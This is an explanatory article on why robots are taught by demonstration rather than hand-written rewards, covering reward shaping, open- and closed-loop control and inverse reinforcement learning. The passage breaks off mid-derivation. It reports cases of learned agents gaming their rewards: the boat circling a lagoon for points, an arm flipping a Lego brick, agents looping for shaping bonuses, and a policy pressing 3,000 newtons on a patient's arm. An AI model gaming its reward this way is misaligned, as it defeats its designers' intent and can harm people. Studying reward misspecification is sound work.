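# Why robots and AI agents are taught by demonstration instead of hand-written rewards, and why replaying memorised action sequences fails

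## Rewards, demonstrations, action sequences and policies

Imitation learning is a branch of robotics and machine learning in which a machine learns a skill from recordings of an expert performing it. The expert is usually a person; the machine may be a robot arm, a vehicle or a game-playing program. In reinforcement learning, its closest relative, a designer writes a rule that scores outcomes, and the machine learns to score well by trial and error, without being shown what to do. One practical reason to use imitation learning is that programming a robot by hand takes specialist skill. Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues (2018), in *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning*, observe that people who are good at a task can demonstrate it even when they don't know how to program it.

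With a demonstration, the designer does not have to write a scoring rule. The simplest way to use a demonstration is to record the movements and play them back. But the machine then stores only a list of actions, which may be wrong as soon as the scene differs from the recording.

One small task is enough to introduce the vocabulary. A robot arm has to lift a cup from a table and set it on a shelf on the wall behind.

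### The cup task as a decision problem

The *state*, written s, is everything about the arm and its surroundings at one moment that affects what happens next. For the cup task, that means the angle and speed of every joint, how far the gripper is open, the cup's position and tilt, how much water it holds, how slippery its glaze is, and where the shelf is. The state includes speeds because a still photograph of a cup in mid-air does not show whether the cup is rising or falling.

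An *observation* is the part of the state that the sensors report, here a camera image and a set of joint angles. The image does not show the weight of the water, and the gripper's fingers hide part of the cup during the grasp. The expert and the robot may also observe the same scene differently. Osa and colleagues describe a person who steers a motion around an obstacle that the robot's sensors miss. The robot learns the detour and makes it even when there is no obstacle. Until the difference between state and observation matters, s can stand for both.

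An *action*, a, is what the arm does in one short time step. If the arm takes ten commands a second, each action is one command that moves the gripper a small distance and opens or closes its fingers. A *transition* is a change from one state to the next, and p(s′ | s, a) is the probability of reaching state s′ after taking action a in state s. We use a probability because the same squeeze can hold the cup on one attempt and let it slip on another.

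That formula doesn't refer to earlier states. This is the Markov property, which means that, given the present state and action, the past adds no information about the future. The state has to include a lot for this to hold. If it left out the water, for example, the way the cup wobbled a second ago would help to predict what the cup does next.

A *reward function*, r(s, a), gives a number to each step, and the *total reward* is the sum of those numbers over an attempt. The reward function is one part of a Markov decision process, the standard formal framework for reinforcement learning. *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, a textbook by Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), defines this process by five things: the states, the actions, the transition probabilities, the reward function and a discount factor γ, which is above 0 and at most 1. The book uses x and u for states and actions, as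 control engineers do, where most of the reinforcement learning literature uses s and a. The discount factor shrinks later rewards, so the total becomes r_1 + γr_2 + γ²r_3 and so on. When γ is near 0, only the next reward counts for much. A task that is over in ten seconds can use γ = 1, which makes the total a plain sum.

### Four descriptions of one job

**A reward function.** Here is one for the cup, with a limit of 100 steps:

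- +10 on the step when the cup stands upright on the shelf and the gripper has let go, which ends the attempt
- −5 on the step when the cup falls, which also ends it
- −0.01 on every other step

A successful attempt that finishes on step 80 collects 79 small penalties and the prize, for a total of 9.21. An attempt that drops the cup on step 40 totals −5.39, and an arm that never moves gets −1. Since luck plays a part, training aims to maximise the *expected* total, the average over many attempts. If successes and drops score like the two above, an arm that succeeds less than about three times in ten averages worse than one that never moves. At first, therefore, the reward function favours doing nothing, which is a mild case of the trouble with hand-written rewards. The function also contains no information about how to hold a cup, so the learner has to find that out by trying.

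To give a **demonstration**, a person might drive the arm through the task with a joystick while a computer logs each state and the person's action: (s_1, a_1), (s_2, a_2), up to (s_80, a_80). *Imitation Learning*, a chapter of lecture notes from Stanford, defines a demonstration as a sequence of state-action pairs that come from the expert's own policy. Real recordings are often less complete. Osa and colleagues point out that when a teacher moves the arm by hand, the log often has the states but lacks the control inputs that would reproduce them, so those inputs have to come from another source.

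**A fixed action sequence.** Delete the states from the log and keep the actions, a_1 to a_T, with T = 80:

- steps 1–25: forward one centimetre per step
- steps 26–30: close the fingers
- steps 31–60: up one centimetre per step
- steps 61–72: forward one centimetre per step
- steps 73–76: down one centimetre per step
- steps 77–80: open the fingers

**A policy.** A policy π(s) is a function that takes the current state and returns an action. A crude one for the cup:

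- fingers empty and cup out of reach: move towards the cup
- open fingers around the cup: close them
- cup in the grip, below the level of the shelf: go up
- cup in the grip, above that level but short of the shelf: go forward
- cup in the grip, over the shelf: lower it and let go

These rules have no step numbers, so if the cup slips out just after the grasp and lands upright on the table, the first rule applies again and the arm goes back for it. Under the fixed sequence, the arm would keep moving up and, at step 77, open its empty gripper over the shelf. In practice, a trained neural network usually replaces such rules.

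Osa and colleagues use "policy" loosely for any rule that produces behaviour, including one that takes the starting situation and returns an entire trajectory. They call that an open-loop policy. Contrasting a policy with an action sequence requires the narrower sense, in which the action depends on the state at the moment of acting.

A policy can be memorised, just as an action sequence can. The Stanford notes describe a car that learns to cross a city by copying an expert driver and ends up with rules such as "at this intersection, turn right". Such a rule is learned by rote, but it is still a policy because the action depends on where the car is, not on how much time has passed. A car that has sat in traffic for five minutes still turns at the correct corner. However, the rules don't cover intersections the expert never visited.

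### What the designer specifies and what the machine stores

Designing a robot that learns a task involves two separate choices, which people tend to conflate when they talk about "teaching a robot by showing it". The designer specifies the task with either a reward or examples, and the machine stores either a sequence of actions or a policy to act from. All four combinations are possible. Osa and colleagues list access to a reward and the form of the policy as separate design decisions.

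Programs that learned to play Atari video games are a familiar example of reward and policy. The game's score serves as the reward, so nobody has to write one. In deep Q-learning, which DeepMind's researchers introduced for these games in 2013, a neural network takes in the state of the game and estimates, for each available action, the total future reward if the program takes that action now. The policy is to choose the action with the highest estimate at every step.

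*Demonstration and policy.* ALVINN, a self-driving vehicle project from 1988 at Carnegie Mellon University, used a neural network to turn camera images into driving actions. The network learned from training examples instead of a reward. Osa and colleagues report that it had an input layer of 30 by 32 units, five hidden units and 30 output units. If every unit feeds every unit in the next layer, that makes only about 5,000 connections, yet the vehicle drove itself across North America. Vision-language-action models, the large networks that now map camera images and a written instruction to robot actions, store the same kind of mapping on a vastly larger scale.

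*Demonstration and sequence.* Factory robots that repeat a recorded motion belong in this category. So does the radio-controlled aerobatic helicopter that Pieter Abbeel and colleagues reported in 2010. The system learned the path for each manoeuvre from an expert pilot's flights. The path did not change during flight, so Osa and colleagues class the planning part of the system as open-loop. The system stored a sequence of desired states rather than raw motor commands.

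Trajectory optimisation, a standard method, is the clearest example of using a reward to produce an action sequence. The engineer writes down a cost, which is a reward with the sign reversed, and equations for how the robot moves. A computer then searches for the series of actions with the lowest total cost. Gammelli and colleagues work through the example of a racing car that must complete a lap in the least time without leaving the track. The answer is a schedule of speed and steering for the whole lap. It keeps the car at its physical limits, which they concede may not be comfortable for passengers.

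| | Stores a sequence | Stores a policy |
|---|---|---|
| **Reward** | Trajectory optimisation (the racing lap) | Atari players |
| **Demonstration** | Aerobatic helicopter (its planned path) | ALVINN |

The rows are less strictly separated than the columns, because a system can use both demonstrations and a reward. AlphaGo, the program that beat a human master at Go, began with a network trained on human games and then improved by reinforcement learning. Inverse reinforcement learning starts with demonstrations, infers a reward function that would explain them, and then looks for a policy that does well by that reward.

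Teaching by demonstration and replaying the recorded actions are separate choices, so when a replay knocks the cup over, the demonstration may still have been good. The replay failed because the designer kept only the actions and discarded the recorded states.

### Open loop and closed loop

Running a fixed action sequence is *open-loop control*: the action depends on the time step, and at most on the state at the very start, so that a_t = f(s_1, t). Running a policy is *closed-loop control*, a_t = π(s_t). The loop in question goes from the action to the state it produces, and through the sensors back to the next action. (A closed-loop rule may consult the clock too, as long as it also uses the current state.)

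Gammelli and colleagues point out that the best action sequence and the best policy produce identical behaviour when the model of the robot is exact, its state is perfectly known and there are no disturbances. They illustrate this with an agent on a small grid with a goal square. In still air, both methods take the same path to the goal. If a wind pushes the agent upwards partway along, the remaining actions in the sequence, which were correct for the old position, lead somewhere else. The policy still gets the agent to the goal because it has an action for the square where the agent now is. So a test under perfectly repeated conditions cannot distinguish a sequence from a policy, however often the agent succeeds.

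Why would anyone use open-loop control, then? Partly because it is cheaper. Working out the best action for every state the robot might meet generally takes far more computation than working out one good series of actions from one starting point. Engineers often compromise by storing a planned trajectory and adding a controller that corrects departures from it:

a_t = ā_t + c(s_t, s̄_t, t)

The bars mark values from the stored plan. The first term is the planned action, and c is a correction that depends on the difference between the actual and planned states.

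This fixes the weakness of playback for some disturbances, depending on which parts of the state go into c. Suppose the correction for the cup task uses only joint angles, so control is closed-loop for the arm's joints but open-loop for the cup's position. If someone bumps the arm's elbow, the measured angles no longer match the stored ones, and the correction pushes the arm back on course. If someone slides the cup ten centimetres to the left, the angles still match, so the correction is zero and the gripper closes where the cup used to be.

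A feedback controller likewise holds the helicopter to a path that the system never revises in flight. Other robots close the loop at several levels and at different speeds. According to Gammelli and colleagues, a typical quadrotor drone's flight controller corrects its motion about 200 times a second, its planner redraws the trajectory about ten times a second, and its three-dimensional map of the surroundings may refresh only twice a second. Calling a robot "closed-loop" is therefore not very informative without specifying what the loop is closed around.

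Factories have long used robots that work only under narrow conditions. A welding robot often needs feedback control to be precise enough, so its exact motor commands are not a fixed list. According to Gammelli and colleagues, the job is reliable because engineers design the workspace along with the robot. For an arm with no feedback about the cup, they would have to make sure the cup is always in the same place.

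## Why a reward function is hard to write by hand

The three-line reward function for the cup describes the goal well enough, but an arm that starts with random movements would learn almost nothing useful from it. Designers usually add rewards for partial progress, and these additions cause many of the best-known failures. Even if learning were instant, the designer would still have to put a number on every aim that matters and find a way to measure it.

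### Rewards that arrive only at success

A *sparse* reward stays at or near zero until the machine completes the task. Trial and error can favour one behaviour over another only if their scores differ, so the learner has to succeed by accident before the prize has any effect. Suppose an arm moving at random gets its fingers around the cup in one attempt in 100, closes them properly in one in 100 of those, and then sets the cup upright on the shelf in one in 1,000 of those. It would succeed once in ten million attempts, which would take about three years at ten seconds an attempt. Meanwhile, attempts that knock the cup over lose five points, so the arm first learns to stay away from the cup.

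*Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation* (Popov, Heess and colleagues, 2017) reports this difficulty in DeepMind's work with a simulated arm that had to pick up one Lego Duplo brick and stack it on another. The arm had six joints and three fingers, started each attempt in a random position and had 7.5 seconds to finish. The reward was 1 for success and 0 otherwise. With this reward, the arm learned to lift a brick when lifting was the whole task, and to stack one when it started with the brick in its grip, but it learned nothing when it had to do both in a row.

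The team then rewarded intermediate steps, which is known as *reward shaping*. The arm got 0.125 for having its fingers near the first brick, 0.25 for holding that brick at least three centimetres above the table, and 1 for the finished stack. When the team rewarded the grasp but not the approach, the arm slowly learned to grasp. When they rewarded both, it learned to grasp sooner but still never stacked the bricks. It learned the whole task only after the team added rewards that varied smoothly with distance, including one that rose from 0.25 to 0.5 as the held brick neared its target. Trained policies eventually stacked the bricks in 95.5% of 1,000 trials.

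Popov and colleagues also found a way to do without the intermediate rewards. They let a controller that could already do the task run for a random number of steps before the learner took over, so the learner often started close to success. A reward for success alone was then enough, and learning took about a million time steps, compared with their upper limit of ten million for learning the task from scratch. They note that a human demonstrator could supply the same starting states.

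### Collecting the points without finishing

A shaped reward for the cup might give +1 for every centimetre the gripper moves towards the cup, nothing for moving away, and +50 for a grasp, which ends the attempt. An arm whose gripper has just reached the cup can close its fingers and get 50, or it can back off ten centimetres without penalty and move forward again for 10. Six of those cycles give it 60, which is more than the grasp, and it can keep repeating them.

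With a limit of 100 steps per attempt, the arm would grasp the cup, but only after repeating the cycle several times. At one centimetre per step, a cycle takes 20 steps, so six cycles don't fit within the limit. However, an arm that starts 25 centimetres away reaches the cup with 75 steps left, and three cycles followed by a five-step grasp take 65. That earns 80, while grasping immediately earns 50.

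Two of the failures Popov and colleagues encountered were of this kind. In one, the arm held on to the brick and never stacked it, because it would have stopped receiving the grasping reward before the stacking reward began. In the other, it learned a grip that earned the reaching and grasping rewards but was no good for stacking. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) gives the general reason for the first failure, which is that a bonus repeated at every step can favour delaying the end of the task. Giving each bonus only once stops the accumulation, but it can still change which attempts score best.

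The most famous case involved no shaping. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild*, published by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei in December 2016, describes an agent trained on the boat-racing game CoastRunners, using the game's existing score as the reward. The game awards points for hitting targets along the course, not for progress around it, but the researchers had assumed that the score would reflect the informal goal of finishing the race. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing each pass to catch them as they reappeared. It caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, yet it scored on average 20% more than human players. People who play to win races had never had reason to exploit the scoring this way.

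### Potential-based shaping

The flaw in the cup's shaped reward has an exact remedy, which Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out long before either of those experiments. The designer chooses a function Φ(s), the *potential*, that gives every state a number for how promising it is. The bonus for going from state s to state s′ is then

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

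where γ is the discount factor. For the cup, let Φ be minus the distance in centimetres from gripper to cup, and let γ = 1. A centimetre of approach still earns +1, but a centimetre of retreat now costs 1. The arm that backs off ten centimetres and returns gets −10 + 10 = 0, however often it repeats the trick.

This works for any path, because the bonuses cancel in a chain. Over an attempt that visits states s_1 to s_T, they add up to

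(Φ(s_2) − Φ(s_1)) + (Φ(s_3) − Φ(s_2)) + … + (Φ(s_T) − Φ(s_{T−1})) = Φ(s_T) − Φ(s_1)

Every potential between the first and the last is added once and subtracted once, so these terms cancel. If Φ is zero in every state that ends an attempt, the sum is −Φ(s_1), which depends only on where the arm started. Every completed attempt that starts 25 centimetres away therefore receives 25 bonus points in total, whether it succeeds or fails. Adding the same amount to every score cannot change which policy scores best. When γ is below 1, the terms of the discounted sum cancel in the same way.

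The guarantee for tasks that end requires a potential of zero in every final state, as Müller and Kudenko restate in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025). Otherwise, two attempts from the same start could collect different bonuses depending on where the gripper was when they stopped. Ng and colleagues also proved that, apart from rescaling the reward, no other kind of addition is safe in general. A designer who uses one therefore needs extra knowledge about the task to be sure that it does no harm.

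The theorem does not guarantee that the arm will learn. Wiewiora showed in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that, for several standard algorithms, the bonus has the same effect as starting the learner with Φ as its first guess at the value of each state, so the quality of that guess affects how long learning takes. If a tall jug stands between the gripper and the cup, for example, a potential based on straight-line distance draws the arm up against the jug.

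Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, measured how much this matters. Their agent had to reach a goal on a nine-by-nine grid by passing through a single gap in either a wall or a strip of lava, while seeing only a small area around itself. They varied only the reward and ran each version ten times on each task. One version had the same flaw as the cup's shaped reward: it gave a bonus for getting closer and no penalty for moving away. None of its 20 runs learned either task, and the agents went in loops in almost every test. Putting the same straight-line distance into the potential-based form fixed this, but on the lava task it brought no clear gain over no shaping at all (final success was 61%, against 76% without shaping, with wide variation between runs). A potential based on the shortest open path reached 93%, but calculating it required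 a map of the grid, so the reward already contained the route that the agent was supposed to find.

The straight-line potential also made training more dangerous. During the first 500,000 steps with the larger view, 53% of attempts ended in lava, compared with 22.5% without shaping. This is partly because the potential must be zero in final states. Suppose the arm's elbow knocks the cup off the table, ending the attempt, while the gripper is still 20 centimetres away. The potential jumps from −20 to 0, so that one clumsy step earns a bonus of 20, while a careful step forward earns 1. A careful arm collects the same 20 points by the end of a full attempt, but a beginner rarely gets that far, so it mostly sees the jump. This kind of shaping leaves optimal behaviour unchanged, but it can still lead a robot to break more things while it learns.

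Even a good potential doesn't guarantee learning. On the wall task with a smaller view, three of the ten runs with the shortest-path potential never learned, while all ten runs without shaping did. Khabibullaev and Dandekar tested whether the cause was a small bonus that the formula gives for standing still when γ is below 1. They changed the potential to turn that bonus into a penalty, but two of ten runs still failed, and the cause is still unknown. These results come from tiny tasks and one algorithm, so the percentages won't carry over to a robot arm.

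A more basic limit is that the theorem preserves the best policy under the designer's original reward, so it helps only when that reward is right. In the boat race, the points for targets were the whole reward, and adding a potential would have left circling the lagoon as the best policy.

### Several aims in one number

The underlying reward is harder to get right when a task has several aims, because combining them into a single total means deciding how much each one counts against the others. The cup task has three aims: success, avoiding breakage and saving time. The reasonable-looking values of +10, −5 and −0.01 imply a trade-off that nobody chose. Trying scores higher than standing still once the arm succeeds about three times in ten, so under this reward an arm is worth using even if it smashes almost seven cups in ten.

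An owner who would accept one broken cup in a hundred needs that threshold to be 99 in 100, which takes a penalty of about −1,000 instead of −5. But the arm can't easily learn from a penalty that large. A beginner that drops half the cups it touches averages around −500, while standing still scores −1, so the arm learns never to move.

Finding this threshold is one of eight checks that Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, applied to published reward functions for self-driving cars. Driving has many more aims than moving a cup. The paper's list includes progress, time, collisions, traffic law, fuel, wear, passenger comfort and the effects on everyone outside the car, and people in different regions would weigh these differently. Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 papers and studied ten closely, writing to the authors for missing details.

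Knox and colleagues could calculate how nine of those ten reward functions score two simple trips. In one, the car drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. In the other, it stays parked. Seven of the nine score the crash higher. All nine, including the two that get this right, fail the calculation that exposed the problem with the cup. They worked out how often a car could crash before each reward function would score leaving it parked higher, and compared the results with rough estimates for American drivers. Even the strictest function scores driving above staying parked for a car that crashes 2,000 times as often as a drunk 16- or 17-year-old. One of the nine came from work on a racing video game, where real-world safety standards don't apply, but the gap is far too large for that to explain it.

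A designer might keep the penalty for crashing low out of concern that a heavy one would teach the car to stay parked. One response is that designers should solve this problem in training, either by starting from a policy that can already drive or by raising the penalty gradually to its true value as the car improves. This seems right in principle, but the designer then has to get both the reward and the schedule right.

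Knox and colleagues judged that 13 of the same 19 papers used shaping, meaning that they rewarded a way of driving, such as keeping to the middle of the lane, not changing lanes or steering straight, rather than its results. These are usually good habits, but a penalty for changing lanes also discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving erratically. None of the eight shaped rewards they examined closely came with a separate statement of the true reward or any argument that the shaping was safe.

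### What the robot can measure

A computer has to work out the reward at every step from something it can measure. A person can easily see that the cup stands upright on the shelf and the gripper has let go, but the robot needs a camera with a view of the shelf, or perhaps a pressure pad, and a program that can tell upright from tilted. A shaped reward is harder to compute because it needs the distance to the cup at every moment, even when the fingers hide the cup. A simulator provides such quantities directly, but Popov and colleagues point out that a real robot would need extra instruments to find the positions of the Lego bricks.

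If a reward measures something slightly different from what the designer intended, the robot tends to learn to exploit the difference. In the Lego experiments, the grasping reward depended on the brick's height, and the team at one stage calculated that height from the wrong reference point on the brick. Turning a brick can raise a point on it without any lifting, so the arm learned to flip it over and earned the grasping reward without grasping the brick. The flipped brick has since become a standard example of a badly specified reward, although it appears in the paper only as one clause in a list of failures, with no figures for how often it happened.

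Some important quantities, such as force, are hard to see. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), by researchers at Anthropic and the University of Edinburgh, compares methods in which language models write and revise the reward. One simulated assistive task was to scratch an itch on a patient's arm. At one point, a policy that scored well on the benchmark's own reward pressed on the arm with more than 3,000 newtons, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms and enough to cause severe pain. Watching the robot isn't a reliable way to catch this, because force doesn't show up on video. When two of the researchers rated clips for whether the robot had completed its task, their ratings correlated strongly with the benchmark's scores for simple manipulation (0.78) but only weakly for the assistive tasks (0.36).

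### A reward tuned in one setting

Designers test a reward function in the situations they think of. If they tune the cup reward on a bare table, it has no term for other objects. If a glass jug is then placed next to the cup, the arm can sweep it to the floor without losing any reward, and will do so whenever that saves a step. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, treat such omissions as normal in reward design and argue that a robot should take the reward it receives as evidence of what the designer wanted in the situations the designer had in mind, and act cautiously elsewhere.

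More testing helps, but it is hard to know what to test. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (He and Dragan, 2021) describes a method that searches for scenarios in which a proposed reward goes wrong. In one scenario it found, a self-driving car crashed on a nearly empty road with two other vehicles, although that scenario counts as easy by the usual measures of difficulty.

A reward function may also work only with the learning algorithm settings used to test it. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, trained agents with 5,196 different reward functions for the same small game and ranked the functions by how well the agents did. They then changed the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.8 and ranked the functions again. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.07, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

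### Would more care be enough?

Most of these failures look like simple mistakes. Someone measured the wrong point on a brick, forgot to penalise moving backwards, or assumed that a game's score measured its goal. Each mistake is easy to fix once found. One could fairly object that a careful, competent designer would avoid them, and that they are not evidence of a problem with rewards themselves.

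Booth and colleagues tested this fairly directly by watching 30 people design a reward for an agent in a simple game. The agent moves around a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. It should spend as many of its 200 steps as possible not hungry, but it can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and at each step it becomes thirsty with probability 0.1. The designer chooses just four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. A reward of 1 whenever the agent is not hungry and 0 otherwise is correct and obvious from the goal, and all the available algorithms could learn from it.

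Nearly all participants (97%) shaped the reward anyway. As a result, 53% submitted a reward function whose best policy was wrong in at least some layouts of the grid. When food and water were in neighbouring corners, 83% of the submissions were valid, compared with 47% when they were in opposite corners.

The transcripts show that most participants ranked the four conditions from best to worst and assigned numbers to match, without adding up what an agent would collect over time. One of them gave −1 for hungry and thirsty, +0.3 for hungry only, −0.35 for thirsty only and +1 for neither. The ranking is defensible, but the best policy under this reward is to drink for ever. An agent that stays at the water and keeps drinking earns 0.3 on nearly every step at almost no risk. If the food is nine steps away, the chance of reaching it before becoming thirsty is 0.9⁹, about 39%, and the agent receives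 −1 for every step back to the water while hungry and thirsty. As with the cup's back-and-forth, the designer judged each moment separately, but the agent maximises the sum.

The study's participants had an hour, and all of them had studied or used reinforcement learning, but they were students, 17 doctoral and seven undergraduate. Booth and colleagues also report that 15 of 22 designers overfitted their reward to an algorithm, meaning that they had tried and dropped a reward that did better with at least one of three standard algorithms. That finding deserves less weight, since the required margin was only about four extra well-fed steps per 200-step game. The 53% figure is more solid because it comes from calculating the best policy directly. The errors were avoidable, as a simple right answer was available, but more than half of a trained group made them in a game with four numbers to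 choose.

Professionals wrote the published driving rewards without the one-hour limit. Checking whether a reward ranks a crash below a parked car takes a few minutes of arithmetic, yet seven of the nine rank the crash higher. Designing by trial and error may be the reason. All eight teams that told Knox and colleagues about their process had adjusted the reward until the car drove acceptably, and 92% of 24 practitioners surveyed by Booth and colleagues had designed their latest reward by trial and error too. Designers who work this way can catch faults that show up in training, but they won't notice that a reward ranks crashing above parking if the car under test never learns to park.

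Hand-written rewards still have such faults. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* includes a check of the hand-written rewards in HumanoidBench, a set of tasks for simulated humanoid robots. Of 67 policies trained to walk or crawl, nine earned more than 75% of the available reward, and two raters from the project's own team judged all nine unnatural. The researchers then scripted two absurd movements, hopping while facing backwards and rocking in place, and these earned a comparable reward. The ratings are limited evidence because they came from only two people on the project, but anyone can see that a robot rocking in place is not walking or crawling.

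In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018) proposed independent reward design, in which people design a separate reward for each setting without worrying about the others. A program then looks for a common reward that would explain all of the separate ones. It assumes that each designed reward is roughly right for its own setting, so a candidate for the true reward gets a higher probability the better it scores the behaviour that the designed reward produces there. Multiplying these probabilities across settings gives a distribution over possible true rewards, and the robot plans with the average reward under that distribution.

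"Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer" compared designing a reward separately for each setting with the usual method of tuning one reward for all the settings at once. Thirty online workers tried both methods in a grid world, and another 60 tried both with a simulated household robot arm. The second group used sliders to set four weights, for the arm's distance from a person's head, the person's torso, a vase and the table. Designing separately took 51.4% less time on average, and participants found it much easier. In new settings, it also reduced the gap between the true reward earned and the best possible by 69.8%.

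The reply is therefore right that part of the difficulty lies in the method, but the gains are limited. In follow-up studies, the two methods performed about equally well when every setting contained all of the relevant features, because each separate problem was then as hard as the whole. The saving in time was clear with five settings but not with three, seven or nine. The procedure also leaves several of the earlier difficulties unsolved. Ratner and colleagues had already chosen the four features and could measure them exactly in simulation, so nobody could forget the vase or misjudge its position.

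The study is also a limited test of writing rewards from scratch, because Ratner and colleagues showed every participant the path the robot should take in each setting and asked for a reward that would produce it. They did this to have a standard to score against, and they acknowledge that designers in practice would have to work out the path themselves. A designer who already has the right path for every setting could give those paths to the robot as demonstrations instead of writing a reward.

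## What a demonstration specifies, and the argument for using one instead

The argument for giving a robot examples has four premises:

1. The designer cannot write a reward function whose maximisation gives the wanted behaviour.
2. Someone can perform the task.
3. The designer can record the performance in a form the machine can use.
4. The recording holds enough information for the machine to act well in new situations.

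If all four claims are true, examples are the better way to specify the task. The failures of hand-written rewards, such as those in the four-number game, support the first claim.

Highway driving is a good case for demonstration because people can do it without being able to write its reward function, which needs an exact weight for each of a driver's many aims. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) write that they can drive competently but don't believe they could specify those weights with confidence. They concede that the reward may be easy to state in English, for example as "personal happiness", but a learning algorithm needs it as a function of the state. People teach teenagers to drive by demonstrating, rather than by giving them a reward function.

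### Performing the task through a robot

Most people can put a cup on a shelf, but doing it with a robot arm and a joystick is much harder. In a 2019 post on the Stanford AI Lab blog, Palan, Landolfi and colleagues described asking several people to steer an arm smoothly to a black pad while avoiding an obstacle. One had extensive experience controlling robots, yet in his recording the motion is choppy and the arm stops short of the pad. The arm has more joints than the joystick has directions, so nobody can control all the joints at once. Controllers with more inputs are unintuitive, so people struggle with those too.

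Poor demonstrations can teach the wrong task. Fifteen people trained the arm using inverse reinforcement learning, and the team tested it in a slightly different layout. In one filmed case, the arm stayed so far from the obstacle that it made no attempt to reach the goal, and many other participants had similar trouble. Palan and colleagues blame low-quality demonstrations. This makes sense if the demonstrations consistently avoided the obstacle but seldom reached the goal, since a reward inferred from them would give avoidance too much weight.

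Their solution relies on people often being able to recognise a good attempt even when they can't produce one. The demonstrations provide only a first guess, in which each candidate reward R has a probability proportional to exp(R(ξ_1) + … + R(ξ_n)), where R(ξ_i) is the total reward that demonstration i would earn. Rewards that score the demonstrations highly become more likely, but none is ruled out. The program then shows the person two new attempts along with the best one so far, which is initially the person's own demonstration, and asks for a ranking. It uses each ranking to update the probabilities. A ranking contains much less information than a full demonstration, so without the demonstrations the program would have to ask for a great many rankings.

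The same 15 people overwhelmingly rated the resulting robot as better at the task. They did not find the method easier to use, mainly because the program took about 45 seconds to generate each question. This small study of one task, run by the method's inventors, is weak evidence about which method is better in general. But the experienced operator's failure to reach the pad is a problem for the second premise whichever method is better. The premise has to mean that someone can perform the task with the robot's body, through the controls available. Even then, a policy that only copies the performance will usually be no better than the person who gave it.

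### Translating between bodies

A person who can't steer the arm could do the task by hand in front of a camera, or wear a glove that records finger movements. This is much easier for the person, but the designer has to work out which robot actions correspond to the human ones. Roboticists call this the *correspondence problem*. The joystick recording of the cup task didn't have this problem, because the person was moving the robot's own gripper.

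Suppose the designer copies the angles of the person's joints. If the person's upper arm and forearm measure 30 and 25 centimetres, their straight arm reaches 55 centimetres. A robot arm with two main links of 40 centimetres each reaches 80 when straight, so the gripper ends up 25 centimetres beyond the cup. Copying the position of the hand instead puts the gripper in the right place, but the robot's elbow may then hit the table. The many finger angles a glove records also have no obvious equivalent on a gripper with two flat fingers that only open and close.

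A third option is to ignore the person's body and copy the path of the cup, letting the robot find its own way to hold and move it. This is often sensible for a cup, but it would be a bad choice for a robot learning to dance. To translate a recording, the designer therefore has to decide which part of the performance matters, and that decision is part of the specification. Even copying the right path doesn't guarantee the same result. A pendulum that swings upright when a person moves it may not swing upright when a robot copies the path of the person's hand.

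Pushing the robot's arm through the motion by hand avoids the difference between human and robot bodies, but the log may still lack the control inputs, and the person may react to things the robot cannot sense. In *A Survey of Imitation Learning*, Zare, Kebria and colleagues (2023) list poor demonstrations and differences between expert and learner among the challenges imitation learning faces in the real world.

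### One recording, two aims

Even a perfect recording in the robot's own terms contains what the expert did but not why. The person who moved the cup might have had either of these aims:

- **Fill the shelf:** +10 when the cup stands on the shelf and the gripper is empty
- **Clear the table:** +10 when nothing stands on the table and the gripper is empty

The penalties for a fall (which now includes a cup that tips over) and for each extra step are the same as before. The room contained one cup, and the shelf was the only other surface within reach, so the only way to empty the table without a fall was to stand the cup on the shelf. The recording therefore earns the same total under both rewards, and so does every other motion the arm could make in that room. More recordings in the same room, however many, would not distinguish the two aims.

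If there is also a bowl on the table next to the cup, a robot whose goal is a full shelf can stop once it has moved the cup, while one whose goal is a clear table has to go back for the bowl. If the table is empty and the cup is on a chair, the first robot should fetch the cup and the second should do nothing.

A person watching would probably guess the aim from other knowledge, such as whether dinner had just finished. A robot can get some of that knowledge from words. For a vision-language-action model, the instruction "clear the table" would settle the aim here, but not whether the cup's exact place on the shelf matters, or whether the person lifted it high to avoid the shelf's edge or out of habit. One more demonstration with the bowl present would also separate the two aims, which suggests that the variety of the recordings matters more than their number.

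### Copying actions and inferring rewards

One of the two main ways to use a set of demonstrations is behavioural cloning, which trains a policy by supervised learning to output the expert's action for each state. It needs no model of how the world responds to actions and takes little computation, as Zare and colleagues note. It also avoids choosing between the two aims, because a policy that reproduces the recording satisfies both. But the training data doesn't determine what the robot does about a bowl, and the robot's own small errors can take it into states the expert never visited, a problem called covariate shift.

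The other way, inverse reinforcement learning, infers a reward, which can still apply where the recorded actions do not. If the designer moves the shelf, the old actions no longer work, but "cup on shelf, not broken" still describes the task. Abbeel and Ng point out that reinforcement learning as a field presupposes that the reward is the "most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task". If so, it makes sense to learn the reward and not just the behaviour. However, this takes a lot of computation, since many methods alternate between estimating a reward and training a policy on it. The robot may also have to try out bad policies during training, which is dangerous in a car or an aircraft.

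Inference also has a problem that better data alone may not solve. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out exactly which rewards are consistent with an expert's policy when the number of states is finite. Let R be the list of rewards, one for each state. Let P be the table of transition probabilities when the robot does what the expert does, and P_a the table when it takes some other action a. The expert's total future reward from each state, V, is the reward now plus the discounted total from the next state:

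V = R + γPV, which gives V = (I − γP)⁻¹R

Here I is the identity matrix. The expert's policy is optimal if, in every state, following the expert leads on average to next states at least as valuable as those that any other action leads to. That means PV ≥ P_aV for every a, or

(P − P_a)(I − γP)⁻¹R ≥ 0
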